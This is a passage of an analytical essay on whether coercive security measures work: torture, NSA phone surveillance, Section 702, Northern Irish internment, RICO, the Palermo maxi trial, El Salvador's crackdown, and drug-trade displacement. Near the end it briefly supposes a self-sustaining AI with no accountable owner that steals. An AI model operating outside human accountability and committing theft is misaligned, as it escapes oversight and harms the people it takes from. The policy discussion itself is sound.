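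Even if Hassner is right, his findings do not support torturing someone to find a bomb about to explode. He concludes that torture is slow and gives fragmentary information at best. The Inquisition could hold a prisoner for months, compare his answers with those of his neighbours, and question him again. Police with an hour left can test an address only by going there, and a prisoner who sends them to the wrong building has gained the time he needs. The French paratroopers in Algiers were in a position more like the Inquisition's, because they could check one prisoner's answers against those of many others.

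*Intelligence and Interrogation*, Hassner's summary of this research, is too sweeping when it says that torture "has never, nor will ever" find the hypothetical ticking bomb. In 2002 German police threatened to torture Magnus Gäfgen, who had kidnapped an 11-year-old boy, and within minutes he told them where the boy was. The boy was already dead, but the information was true. The police had unusual advantages, because they had seen Gäfgen collect the ransom and knew that he had the answer. An interrogator who is unsure whether he has the right man lacks these advantages, and if the prisoner is innocent, he cannot stop the torture by telling the truth.

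### Interrogation without force

Interrogators can get information from prisoners without torture. The British psychologists Laurence and Emily Alison studied hundreds of recorded police interviews with terrorism suspects. Suspects gave more useful information when officers showed respect, listened, and reminded them that they were free not to talk. Even small amounts of sarcasm or pressure made suspects less cooperative. Jane Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues interviewed interrogators and people who had been detained, in several countries, and found that prisoners disclosed more, and sooner, when interrogators had built rapport with them.

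These studies do not show that rapport works better than torture, because neither compared the two. An officer may also find it easier to be friendly to a suspect who is already willing to talk, so cooperation could produce rapport as well as result from it. The Texas Law Review essay *Toward a Science of Torture?* argues that nobody could conduct a rigorous comparison and that trying would be unethical. Hassner makes the same objection to claims that either method works better.

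Torture sometimes produces true information, but there is no good evidence that it produces more than lawful questioning does. Lawful questioning also avoids the risk of a scandal like Abu Ghraib.

### America's telephone records

Bulk surveillance collects information about a whole population so that investigators can search it later. Its supporters argue that investigators cannot get a warrant for someone they have never heard of, and that a database of phone calls could reveal a terrorist's unknown associates. They often cite Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the September 11 hijackers, who had phoned an al-Qaida safe house in Yemen from San Diego.

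From 2006, under a court's interpretation of a section of the Patriot Act, American phone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of most of their customers' calls. The records showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone had said. An analyst started with a suspicious number, found everyone who had been in contact with it, and then repeated the step twice. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, gave an example of how fast this grows. If every number has 75 new contacts, one search reaches:

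75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers at the third step

After Edward Snowden revealed the NSA's bulk collection of domestic phone records in 2013, officials defended the agency by saying that its surveillance had helped to disrupt 54 terrorist plots or similar events. Only about a dozen of these involved the phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified material, examined those cases and reported in January 2014 that it had found no threat to the United States in which the records made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to the Somali group al-Shabaab. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

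The board also disagreed with the government about al-Mihdhar. The NSA was already monitoring the house in Yemen, so it could have looked for calls between the house's phone number and the United States without collecting everyone else's records. Two of the board's five members objected to judging the programme mainly by the plots it stopped, because they thought it was also useful for setting priorities and for showing that a foreign plot had no American connections.

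Congress replaced the programme in 2015. Phone companies now kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval to obtain those connected to a particular number, up to two steps away. In 2017 the NSA still received more than 534 million records, many of them duplicates, from orders aimed at 40 targets. It shut the new programme down in 2019, after technical faults gave it records it had no right to receive. In 2020 the board reported that the new programme had cost $100 million over four years and produced 15 intelligence reports, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to check a person and take no further action, and the other led it to open an investigation.

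Peter Bergen and colleagues at New America, a research institute in Washington, reached a similar conclusion from public records in 2014. They studied 225 people whom the United States had charged with or linked to terrorism inspired by al-Qaida since 2001. Most of the investigations began with informers, tips or ordinary police work, and at most 1.8 per cent began with the phone records. The public records did not show how more than a quarter of the investigations began, so surveillance may have played a larger part than the researchers could see. The board's conclusion is less open to this objection because its members could read the secret files.

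### A million false alarms

Searching a whole population for a few dangerous people would produce many false alarms even if the method were very accurate. Suppose a country of 100 million people has 1,000 terrorists, and a computer program flags 99 per cent of the terrorists and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will find 990 terrorists, but it will also flag 999,990 innocent people, which is 1 per cent of the other 99,999,000.

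| Group the program searches | Terrorists it flags | Innocent people it flags | Innocent people for each terrorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people, including 1,000 terrorists | 990 | 999,990 | About 1,010 |
| 10,000 contacts of known suspects, including 100 terrorists | 99 | 99 | 1 |

When the program screens the whole population, a person it flags has only about a one in 1,000 chance of being a terrorist. If checking each flagged person took one investigator a day, 5,000 investigators would need a full working year to get through the list. The program is far more useful on the smaller group because terrorists are much more common in it.

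A second, equally accurate test would cut the list to about 10 innocent people for each terrorist if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. But real tests often make the same mistakes. A journalist who phones militants may look suspicious in her call records, travel and bank transfers, all for the same innocent reason.

The NSA's phone programme differed somewhat because analysts started with a phone number they already suspected. But each further step from that number brought in more ordinary people and moved the search closer to the first row of the table. AI could make checking a million people much cheaper, but strangers would still be examining those people's private lives, and some of the remaining errors could lead to an arrest or a frozen bank account.

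### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act permits more targeted collection. Intelligence agencies choose foreigners they believe to be abroad, and American companies must hand over those people's emails, calls and other messages without a separate warrant for each target. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported in July 2014 that this surveillance had been valuable, and that in about 30 cases it had first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot. Most of the cases the Board examined involved only people and plots abroad. But in 2009, the NSA was monitoring an al-Qaida member's email address in Pakistan when Najibullah Zazi, who lived in Colorado, wrote to ask about making explosives. The FBI identified Zazi and stopped his plan to bomb the New York subway.

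Targeted surveillance can still cover many people. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and they also collect the messages of Americans who communicate with those targets. The FBI can search this material for an American's messages without a warrant. It made 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, after tightening its approval rules, which Congress wrote into law in 2024. The government has not published enough information for outsiders to tell whether the FBI missed anything by searching less.

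Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, after Congress failed to agree on an extension. Collection has continued because a court approved it in March for a year, and the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, calculates that it can go on until 17 March 2027. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports the government's claim that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this surveillance. That figure shows that officials use the information a great deal, but it doesn't show how many attacks the surveillance has prevented.

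Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pressing to renew the surveillance powers before the new Congress meets. In mid-November it was still undecided whether the renewal would go into the annual defence bill. Guariglia (2026), in *Mass Surveillance Is Too Important to Shove into Must-Pass Bill*, opposes including it, and civil liberties groups want Congress to require a warrant for searches of Americans' messages. That requirement would restrict how the FBI uses the material but would still let the agencies monitor foreign targets.

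### Internment in Northern Ireland

Detention without trial removes dangerous people whom a court might not convict, perhaps because witnesses are afraid or the evidence would expose an informer. It can also give the police time to question them. Northern Ireland used internment, the detention of suspected members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) without trial, in 1939–45 and 1956–62, and it succeeded both times. The Republic of Ireland interned suspects at the same time, so the IRA could not escape across the border.

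In 1971 the Republic of Ireland refused to take part in internment, or detention without trial. Northern Ireland's prime minister, Brian Faulkner, was under pressure from hard-line Protestants to stop a growing IRA bombing campaign, and he persuaded the British government to support internment against the advice of senior army officers. MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, had suggested limiting it to Greater Belfast.

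On 9 August, 3,000 troops raided homes across Northern Ireland and arrested 342 people. Only 55 of them were members of the Provisional IRA, according to *Counterterrorism and just intelligence, an oxymoron?* (Williams, 2022). The police lists were years out of date, and soldiers sometimes took a son instead of his father. Many IRA leaders were already in hiding or in the Republic. The authorities released 116 people within two days. They arrested no Protestant paramilitaries until February 1973, although these groups had also killed people. By the time internment ended in December 1975, the authorities had detained 1,981 people, of whom 107 were Protestants or loyalists, according to *Internment* (Melaugh).

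Interrogators used hooding, loud noise, stress positions and deprivation of sleep and food on 14 of the men. An official inquiry, the Parker Committee, credited these methods with helping to identify up to 700 IRA members and establish who was responsible for about 85 unsolved incidents. Williams also cites historians who argue that internment improved intelligence over time and removed important commanders, and that the Belfast IRA felt the effects by 1974. But the new intelligence had to make up for the IRA's new recruits and for the loss of cooperation from Catholics who had not previously opposed the army. The British government banned the five methods in 1972, and the European Court of Human Rights later judged them inhuman and degrading.

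The violence grew much worse after internment began. The conflict had killed 31 people in 1971 before then, about one a week, according to Irish Echo's *Internment and its calamitous fallout*. Another 35 died by the end of August, and 495 died in 1972, more than nine a week. Melaugh lists 17 deaths in the first 48 hours of internment, including 10 Catholic civilians whom soldiers shot.

Internment did not cause all of these deaths. There had already been more than 300 explosions in the first seven months of 1971, and other events provoked anger, above all the army's killing of unarmed civilians in Derry on Bloody Sunday in January 1972. But those killings took place at a march against internment, so they were partly a consequence of the policy. The spread of the fighting is more persuasive evidence of internment's effect. Before internment, the IRA had carried out only two successful targeted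 killings outside Belfast and Derry. Afterwards, it became much stronger in the countryside, where soldiers had just broken into homes in places that had seen little violence.

### Six British measures

*The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined internment and five other British measures between 1969 and 1992. It used a Cox proportional hazard model to estimate whether the risk of another attack at any given time rose or fell after each measure began.

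According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the risk rose after three of the measures:

- internment
- the policy of treating convicted paramilitaries as ordinary criminals and giving the local police responsibility for security
- the killing of three IRA members by British soldiers in Gibraltar in 1988

Two other measures had no detectable effect. Only Operation Motorman, in July 1972, reduced the risk. The army sent a force of over 30,000 into the parts of Belfast and Derry that the IRA and other paramilitaries had closed to it. The government announced the operation in advance, and many IRA members left before the soldiers arrived, so there was little fighting.

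The comparison follows Northern Ireland over time, without a similar place that lacked these policies to compare it with. Attacks might therefore have risen or fallen for other reasons, especially in 1971 and 1972, when so much happened at once. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that tougher measures reliably deter violence. They also contradict the idea that lawful treatment always calms a conflict, because attacks increased after paramilitaries were tried in court and then treated as ordinary prisoners. IRA prisoners wanted recognition as political prisoners, and ten republicans died on hunger strike for it in 1981.

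Detention without trial has had better results in Malaya and El Salvador than in Northern Ireland. Britain used it throughout its successful campaign in Malaya, and murders in El Salvador fell steeply after the government began mass arrests of suspected gang members in 2022. In Northern Ireland, about five of every six people the army arrested were not in the Provisional IRA, and the leaders it most wanted could wait across an open border.

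## Can states break mafias and gangs within the law?

American and Italian police often knew who the mafia's bosses were but could not convict them. Under ordinary criminal law, courts try a person for a particular act, and a boss seldom commits the act himself. He gives an order to a deputy, who passes it to a captain, who picks a gunman. If the police caught the gunman, he usually kept quiet, and so did the neighbours, because the mafia killed people who talked. If he went to prison, the organisation could easily replace him.

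Courts also tended to try each crime separately. A jury hearing a builder's complaint of extortion might learn nothing about the defendant's moneylending or his associates' murders, because the rules of evidence exclude other crimes that could prejudice the jury. These rules protect people from being convicted on their reputation, but they also kept juries from learning about the organisation behind the crimes. Both countries eventually changed the law so that prosecutors could make the organisation part of the case.

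### RICO and the Commission trial

In 1970 the United States passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). Its main offence is conducting an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering activity, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 109 RICO Charges*. The enterprise can be a company, a union or an informal group such as a mafia family. Racketeering activity means any of a long list of existing crimes, including murder, extortion and bribery. According to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *RICO—Pattern of Racketeering Activity*, a pattern requires at least two such acts within ten years of each other. The acts must be related and must amount to or threaten continuing crime. Prosecutors must still prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt.

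RICO would have achieved little without evidence from inside the mafia. A 1968 law let agents tap phones and plant microphones if they convinced a judge that ordinary methods had failed, were unlikely to work or were too dangerous. The statute that contained RICO also authorised the government to protect witnesses, and US marshals began giving them new names and homes.

Prosecutors combined these powers against the Commission, a committee of the bosses of New York's five mafia families. They treated the Commission itself as the enterprise. More than 200 federal agents worked on the five-year investigation, and judges approved 171 wiretaps, according to The Mob Museum's *The bosses of the Mafia Commission were indicted 40 years ago*. The indictment came in February 1985. At the ten-week trial in 1986, jurors heard about the 1979 murder of a mafia boss and a scheme in which concrete companies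 paid the families 2 per cent of large building contracts. The prosecution's main evidence was over 100 recorded conversations from homes, cars and social clubs, according to the University of Virginia School of Law's *The Mob Commission Trial*.

The jury convicted all eight men who were still on trial. Seven received 100 years in prison and the eighth received 40. Robert Blakey, who helped draft RICO, told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that older prosecutions had removed "one guy at a time", while this one had removed "the heads of the herd".

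The families found new bosses. John Gotti, who had arranged the murder of one of the indicted bosses, took over the Gambino family and won three trials, one with the help of a bribed juror. Prosecutors convicted him in 1992 with recordings and the testimony of his deputy, Salvatore Gravano, who admitted to 19 murders and served only about five years. They had also convicted Anthony Salerno as boss of the Genovese family, when he was in fact a front for Vincent Gigante, who stayed out of prison until 1997.

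The government used court supervision to attack the mafia's hold on unions, which was harder to replace than a boss. The mafia used that hold to steal from pension funds and to threaten employers with strikes. RICO also allows civil lawsuits, which need less proof than a criminal trial, and in 1988 the government used that law to sue the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union. Under a settlement the next year, court-appointed officials could investigate corruption, discipline members and supervise elections. Federal courts oversaw the union for more than 25 years.

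All five New York families still exist, but they have lost most of their power over unions and industries. In October 2025 prosecutors charged members and associates of several families with running rigged poker games, a modest business compared with taking a cut of Manhattan's concrete contracts. The decline is probably due in large part to RICO, although the families also lost customers to legal gambling and recruits to the break-up of the old Italian neighbourhoods.

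### The Palermo maxi trial

In September 1982, the Sicilian mafia, Cosa Nostra, murdered General Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, whom the government had sent to Palermo to fight it. Ten days later, Italy passed a law that made belonging to a mafia-type association a crime in itself. The law also let courts seize a suspected mafioso's property without convicting him of a crime, if the property was out of proportion to his income and he could not show that he had obtained it lawfully.

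Two years later Tommaso Buscetta, a mafioso whose rivals had killed two of his sons, began explaining Cosa Nostra's structure to the investigating judge Giovanni Falcone. Falcone and his colleagues checked such testimony against bank records and other evidence. They sent 476 people for trial, according to the Italian Parliament, and the trial opened in a specially built bunker in February 1986. The Los Angeles Times' *13 Mafia Leaders Get Life Terms* (1987) reported that the court heard 1,314 people, including 395 defendants. In December 1987 the court convicted 338 people and acquitted 114, according to Time's *Italy Hitting Back Sentences for 338 mafiosi*.

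Dovizio writes in *E cadde sua eccellenza l'omertà* that the trial established that the mafia, which many Italians had thought of as a Sicilian custom or mentality, was a structured criminal association. An appeal court weakened this finding and reduced many sentences, but Italy's highest court restored the finding in January 1992.

Cosa Nostra had expected its political contacts to get the convictions overturned. In May 1992 it used half a ton of explosives to blow up the motorway near Palermo as Falcone drove past, according to Il Mattino di Sicilia. The bomb killed Falcone, his wife and three police officers. In July a car bomb killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino and five officers. More bombs followed in Florence, Rome and Milan. The attacks of 1992–93 killed 21 people, according to PAMI's *Le Istituzioni contro le mafie* (2023).

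The Italian government sent soldiers to Sicily and imposed a strict prison regime, 41-bis, that cut mafia bosses off from the outside so they could not give orders. Police caught the head of Cosa Nostra, Salvatore Riina, in January 1993. By 1996 more than 1,000 members of Italy's mafias had turned state's evidence in return for protection and shorter sentences.

Some of this testimony was false. Vincenzo Scarantino, a petty criminal, claimed to have helped kill Borsellino, and courts relied on his testimony to sentence at least seven innocent men to life in prison for the murder. A man who had taken part in the killing confessed in 2008, but a court did not formally clear the convicted men until 2017. In 2018, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated the rights of Bernardo Provenzano, Riina's successor, by keeping him under 41-bis when he was dying and mentally impaired.

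Cosa Nostra still extorts businesses and sells drugs, but it has not had a working central commission for decades. When Palermo's bosses tried to re-establish one in 2018, police arrested dozens of people. Mafia murders across Italy fell from about 700 in 1991 to fewer than 30 a year recently. The 'Ndrangheta, from Calabria, benefited most from Cosa Nostra's decline and is now Italy's most powerful mafia and a major cocaine importer. The state is still fighting it, and a Calabrian court convicted 207 people in another mass trial in 2023.

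### El Salvador's state of emergency

El Salvador's gangs, chiefly MS-13 and Barrio 18, controlled neighbourhoods and got most of their income from extortion. In 2012 the government arranged a truce that cut murders from 14 a day to five, according to the Inter-American Dialogue (2025). The truce collapsed, and by 2015 the country had 106 homicides per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world. The rate had roughly halved by 2018, the year before Nayib Bukele became president.

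*The Bukele Model* (Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara, 2024) reports that Bukele made a secret deal with the gangs, whose leaders kept murders down in return for better prison conditions and protection from extradition. His government denied this, but the United States imposed sanctions on two of its officials in 2021 for negotiating with the gangs. The homicide rate that year was 18.1 per 100,000 people, so most of the fall from the 2015 peak came before the mass arrests.

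The deal apparently broke down in March 2022, when gangs killed 87 people in three days. The legislature declared a state of emergency that allowed warrantless arrests, suspended the right to a lawyer and let the authorities intercept private communications. It has renewed the measure every month since. Diario Co Latino's *Salvadoreños vivirán otra Navidad bajo el régimen de excepción* (2026) reports that the 57th extension runs until 27 December 2026. By September 2026 the authorities had detained 93,162 people, about 1.5 per cent of the population, according to La Prensa's *Prorrogan el régimen de excepción que suma más de 93,000 arrestos* (2026).

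El Salvador's government reported 114 homicides in 2024 and 82 in 2025, when the rate was 1.3 per 100,000 people. In July 2026 it put that year's rate at 0.90, according to *El Salvador Records Lowest Homicide Rate in Its Modern History* (El Salvador in English, 2026).

These counts leave out bodies in hidden graves, suspects killed by the security forces and violent deaths in prison, as El Salvador Now's *Criminologist challenges data on 1000 homicide free days* (2025) points out. Leaving out the graves matters most for the years before the emergency. Renteria's *In El Salvador, Discrepancy Over Deaths and Mass Graves Alarms Critics* reports that the authorities recovered 207 bodies from such graves between June 2019 and February 2022. Some of the apparent fall in murders during the secret deal may therefore have come from gangs hiding their victims.

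Deaths in prison are a larger problem for the recent figures. Human rights groups have recorded 570 deaths in custody since March 2022, or about 127 a year. That annual average is higher than the official number of homicides in 2025. Counting all 127 as homicides would raise the 2025 rate from 1.3 to about 3.3. That would still be less than a fifth of the 2021 rate, so the undercount is serious but cannot explain the decline.

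*Crime Impacts of El Salvador's Crackdown Policy* (Santos, Silverio-Murillo and colleagues, 2026) estimates what would have happened without the state of emergency. It combines figures from Guatemala, Honduras and Mexico into a "synthetic" El Salvador whose homicide rate followed the real one until early 2022. Afterwards the synthetic rate stayed at about 5 per 100,000 people each quarter, while the real one fell to 1 or less. The estimated reduction in homicides is 80 per cent. Street robbery fell by 29 per cent, but other theft and assault did not measurably change.

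Santos and colleagues also compared Salvadoran and Honduran departments. They estimated the fall at 48 per cent and attributed about half of it to the detentions. Both figures look too high. The 48 per cent is a difference in logarithms reported as a percentage, and the correct conversion gives about 38 per cent. The same correction reduces the detentions' share to about a third. Both comparisons also rely on police counts of homicides.

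### Wrongful arrests and captured courts

*Statement of Juan Pappier* (2026), testimony for Human Rights Watch to a US congressional commission, accepts that homicides have fallen sharply and people feel safer. But police officers told the organisation that they had daily arrest quotas and that some arrests relied on fabricated evidence or anonymous calls. Judges hold hearings for as many as 1,800 defendants at once. About 90 per cent of detainees were still awaiting trial, and Pappier estimates that 117,000 people were in prisons built for 50,000.

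The Salvadoran government says it has released about 8,000 people after finding them innocent, according to Amnesty International USA. That is roughly 9 per cent of those it had arrested by then. The Palermo court acquitted a quarter of its defendants after hearing the evidence against each one. Most Salvadoran detainees have not had a trial, so nobody knows how many are innocent, and the two figures can't show which country's police made more mistakes. Some detainees have died without a trial. El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, traced three unconvicted prisoners whom the state had buried in mass graves without telling their families. Their bodies showed signs of violence.

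Before the emergency began, Bukele and his party had removed the officials most likely to stop him. In 2021 his party's legislators dismissed the attorney general and the five judges of the constitutional chamber, and he replaced many lower judges. Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara argue that arrests on this scale were possible only because of these removals. He won a second term in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on re-election, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026).

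### Why the gangs did not fight back

Earlier crackdowns in Latin America usually made violence worse. Gangs under attack have reason to shoot back, and in Mexico, arresting cartel leaders led to splits and fighting over succession. El Salvador's security forces, by contrast, met almost no resistance.

Scale was part of the reason. Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara calculate that El Salvador arrested 1,221 people per 100,000 in two years, compared with 107 per 100,000 in the first 43 months of Mexico's drug war. El Salvador is also small, and its gangs were much poorer than the Mexican cartels.

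The secret deal may also have weakened the gangs. Their imprisoned leaders got most of the benefits, while members on the street had to give up violence they relied on for extortion. To keep control, the leaders refused to appoint deputies outside prison, so once the government cut off their communications, nobody could organise a response. The gangs had committed waves of murders in 2020 and 2021, and each time the government's reaction had faded within days, so in March 2022 many members probably expected to hide for a week and then carry on.

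This account fits what gang members told El Faro, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of a single case. If it is right, a government cannot repeat Bukele's success just by building a large prison.

### Honduras and Ecuador

Honduras declared its own emergency in December 2022, at first in 162 neighbourhoods. By one estimate, police made only 1,960 additional arrests in the first year. Homicides fell, mostly because fewer people were killed in personal disputes, but extortion rose by 11 per cent and clashes between criminal groups and the state rose by 45 per cent. Murders later declined further. Prensa Latina (2026) reports 2,330 in 2025, which is a little over 20 per 100,000 people, compared with almost 40 in 2021. The murder rate fell substantially even though Honduras arrested far less than 1 per cent of its population, but it is unclear how much the emergency contributed.

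In Ecuador, President Daniel Noboa declared an emergency in January 2024 after a gang leader escaped from prison. The gangs responded by taking nearly 200 prison guards hostage and storming a television studio during a live broadcast. Noboa then declared an "internal armed conflict", and the authorities made about 11,000 arrests in two months. Killings dropped at first, but kidnapping and extortion surged.

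Police in Ecuador had counted 7,026 violent deaths in 2026 by mid-November, 11.5 per cent fewer than a year earlier, according to The Rio Times' *Ecuador Killings Fall 11.5% as Attacks Go On* (2026). At that pace, the annual rate would be about 44 per 100,000 people, only slightly below the rate of 47 in 2023, the year before the crackdown.

Meléndez-Sánchez and Vergara note that both presidents faced legislatures they did not control, which limited how far they could go. But Ecuador's gangs earn far more from cocaine than El Salvador's ever did from extortion, and neither country had an earlier deal that disarmed its gangs. Three countries are too few to show which difference mattered most.

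### Speed, mistakes and the power to stop

The strongest argument for El Salvador's approach is the number of people who might have died during a slower one. If Santos and colleagues' synthetic comparison is right, the emergency prevented about 1,000 murders a year. The American and Italian mafias went on killing during slower prosecutions. American prosecutors took 16 years after RICO became law to convict the Commission, and Italy's maxi trial took almost six years from opening to final judgment.

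Some of that delay came from writing the laws and learning to use them, which a country has to do only once. RICO and Italy's 1982 law changed what prosecutors could prove and what courts could seize, but a judge could still acquit. A legislature could similarly make it an offence to run a self-sustaining AI that has no accountable owner. Police could then act before the AI stole anything, which would narrow the gap that Otto and SammyDMartin saw in giving defender AIs only police powers.

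Redesigned laws can also reach further than legislators intended. American prosecutors used RICO against stock traders in the 1980s, and confiscation without a conviction can ruin people who merely kept poor records. But the people affected could appeal to judges the government had not chosen for loyalty, and voters could replace the legislators.

El Salvador has weakened both of these checks, so it has few ways to correct mistakes or end the emergency against the president's wishes. El Faro reported in February 2023 that the government had dismantled the gangs. When legislators extended the emergency in September 2026, they cited continuing drug trafficking and attempts to recruit young people. Almost every country has both problems, so by that standard the emergency could continue indefinitely.

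## Do criminal networks just move and adapt under pressure?

As Cosa Nostra declined, the 'Ndrangheta took over much of its drug business, and Italians could still buy cocaine. This is an example of displacement, in which crime moves to another place, time, method or group in response to enforcement. If all crime moved this way, police could influence who committed it and where, but could not reduce it.

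A burglar who finds a patrol on his usual street can try the next street, come back at three in the morning, break into shops instead of houses, get in by posing as a plumber, or give up burglary for fraud. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* classes these as changes of place, time, target, tactics and offence. If the police arrest him, another burglar may take over his street. The Center calls this replacement because the first burglar has not moved, but residents are still burgled.

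Displacement is often partial. If patrols prevent 100 crimes on one street and 50 extra crimes happen round the corner, there are still 50 fewer crimes. The crimes that move may also become more or less serious. In the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, crime also falls in nearby areas that got no extra police, perhaps because offenders do not know where the patrols stop.

### Why drug dealers are easy to replace

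Arresting one burglar does not make burglary more profitable for others. Arresting a cocaine dealer can make dealing more profitable, because his customers still want cocaine. Enforcement also makes the work riskier, so dealers charge more. How much less people then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in the amount they buy for each 1 per cent rise in price. For cocaine it is about −0.5, according to research cited by Dell (2015), in *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*. If the price rose by 10 per cent, users would buy about 5 per cent less, and their total spending would change by a factor of:

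1.10 × 0.95 = 1.045

Dealers would therefore take in 4.5 per cent more money. Much of it might only compensate them for the extra risk, but each imprisoned dealer leaves customers whom someone else can supply.

The United States imprisoned fifteen times as many people for drug offences in 2000 as in 1980. Kuziemko and Levitt, cited by Dell, estimate that this increase made cocaine only 5 to 15 per cent more expensive than it would otherwise have been. With a price elasticity of demand of −0.5, that would have cut consumption by 2.5 to 7.5 per cent.

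### Coca in Peru, Bolivia and Colombia

Most of the world's coca, the raw material for cocaine, grows in Colombia, Peru and Bolivia. In the 1990s Peru and Bolivia destroyed large areas of it, and Colombian farmers planted more. After 2000 Colombia sprayed its coca fields from the air with American help, and cultivation recovered in Peru and Bolivia.

| Thousands of hectares of coca | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2024 |
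|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 121 | 43 | 61 | 90 |
| Bolivia | 50 | 15 | 31 | 34 |
| Colombia | 40 | 163 | 62 | 261 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 212 | 221 | 154 | 385 |

These are United Nations estimates. The 2024 total comes from UNODC's *Trends in coca cultivation and cocaine manufacture*, and the Colombian figure for that year comes from Murcia's *Cultivos de hoja de coca alcanzaron 261.000 hectáreas* (2026). Bolivia's 2024 figure is calculated from Erbol's *UNODC reporta aumento de cultivos de coca en el Trópico* (2026), which reports a 7 per cent rise to 36,400 hectares in 2025. Peru's figure is the total minus the other two.

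The 1990s fit the theory of displacement very well. Coca cultivation fell by about 114,000 hectares in Peru and Bolivia and rose by 123,000 in Colombia. The next decade fits less well. In these figures, Colombia lost about 100,000 hectares and its neighbours gained only 34,000, although Dell cites research that found total cultivation unchanged. Eradication seems to have reduced the total area for a while, but growers also learned to get more cocaine from each hectare.

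Since 2014, the world's coca area has almost tripled, and cocaine production has more than quadrupled, to 4,100 tons in 2024. Displacement cannot explain this growth, because moving coca from one place to another doesn't increase the total. Colombia stopped aerial spraying in 2015, and demand grew in Europe. Peru's harvest has fallen for three years running, according to LatinNews' *Peru bucks Andean trend of rising coca cultivation* (2026), while cultivation in Colombia and Bolivia rose between 2023 and 2024. That could be displacement, or the governments and farmers in each country could have made separate decisions.

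### Mexican elections decided by a few votes

In December 2006 Mexico's new president, Felipe Calderón of the National Action Party (PAN), sent troops against the drug cartels. Drug-related violence then killed more than 50,000 people in about five years. Critics blamed the crackdown, while its defenders said the government had intervened where violence was already rising. Comparing places with and without crackdowns could not settle the argument.

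Dell used close elections for mayor, much as she and Querubin later compared Vietnamese hamlets just above and below a cut-off. PAN mayors had reason to help the president's campaign because they needed the party's support for their next job, and they could help because they appointed the local police chief and could pass information to federal forces. Luck largely decided which towns got a PAN mayor when the margin was a few votes, whereas towns the PAN won by 30 points probably differed in many ways from towns it lost by 30.

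The method fits one line to the towns the PAN lost and another to the towns it won, and measures the gap between them at a margin of zero:

killings = a + b × W + f(margin)

W is 1 if the PAN won and 0 if it lost, f(margin) allows killings to vary with the size of the victory or defeat, and b is the effect of a PAN victory. The main sample had 152 municipalities with margins of 5 points or less, and the PAN had won 70 of them. Before the elections, the municipalities it won and those it lost did not differ significantly on any of 25 characteristics, such as income and population.

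After the new mayors took office, towns the PAN had narrowly won had 27 to 33 more drug-related killings a year per 100,000 people than towns it had narrowly lost. Such killings rose to 5.5 times their pre-election level where the PAN won and doubled where it lost. More than 85 per cent of drug-related violence consisted of traffickers killing each other, and killings rose most in towns valuable to traffickers. Dell concludes that crackdowns weakened the gang controlling a town, and that rivals then tried to seize the town.

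Dell also tested whether the drugs moved. Her model assumed that traffickers take the cheapest roads to the American border and avoid towns where the PAN has just won a close election. When the model predicted a new route through a municipality, the value of drugs seized there rose by 18 per cent, and the monthly chance of a drug-related killing rose from 4.8 to 6.2 per cent. Dell had not used the seizures to predict the routes, so this is good evidence that traffic moved, but it does not show how much moved and how much stopped.

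### Removing cartel leaders

Gabriela Calderón, Robles and colleagues (2015) object in *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* that Dell had no direct measure of what the government did in each town. However, Dell does report that arrests of senior traffickers, though rare, were about twice as common after close PAN victories.

Calderón and colleagues studied the capture or killing of 18 cartel leaders and 119 lieutenants, who ran the business in particular areas, by the government between December 2006 and 2010. They compared the municipalities where this happened with weighted combinations of others with similar earlier homicide trends, using killings of men aged 15 to 39 as a proxy for cartel violence. In the six months after a leader's removal, these killings were 31 to 37 per cent higher than expected, depending on the method, and killings of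 other people were about 34 per cent higher. Removing a lieutenant had no clear effect in the municipality where it happened.

They suggest four reasons why removing a leader might increase violence:

- His deputies fight over who will replace him.
- Rival cartels attack while his group is weak.
- Local gunmen who no longer answer to anyone turn to kidnapping and extortion.
- The cartel attacks the state, either as a warning or in the hope that the government will blame a rival.

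The third reason could explain why killings rose among people outside the drug trade. But the estimates for leaders rest on few cases, and the increase where leaders were removed was no longer statistically reliable after six months. In *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, Lindo and Padilla-Romo found that removing leaders mainly affected working-age men, and that the first major military operations did not themselves increase homicides.

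These results are compatible with Johnston's finding that governments were more likely to defeat insurgents after removing a leader, because a cartel can lose a war even as killings increase. Unlike many insurgent leaders, a dead cartel leader also leaves behind a profitable smuggling route for others to fight over.

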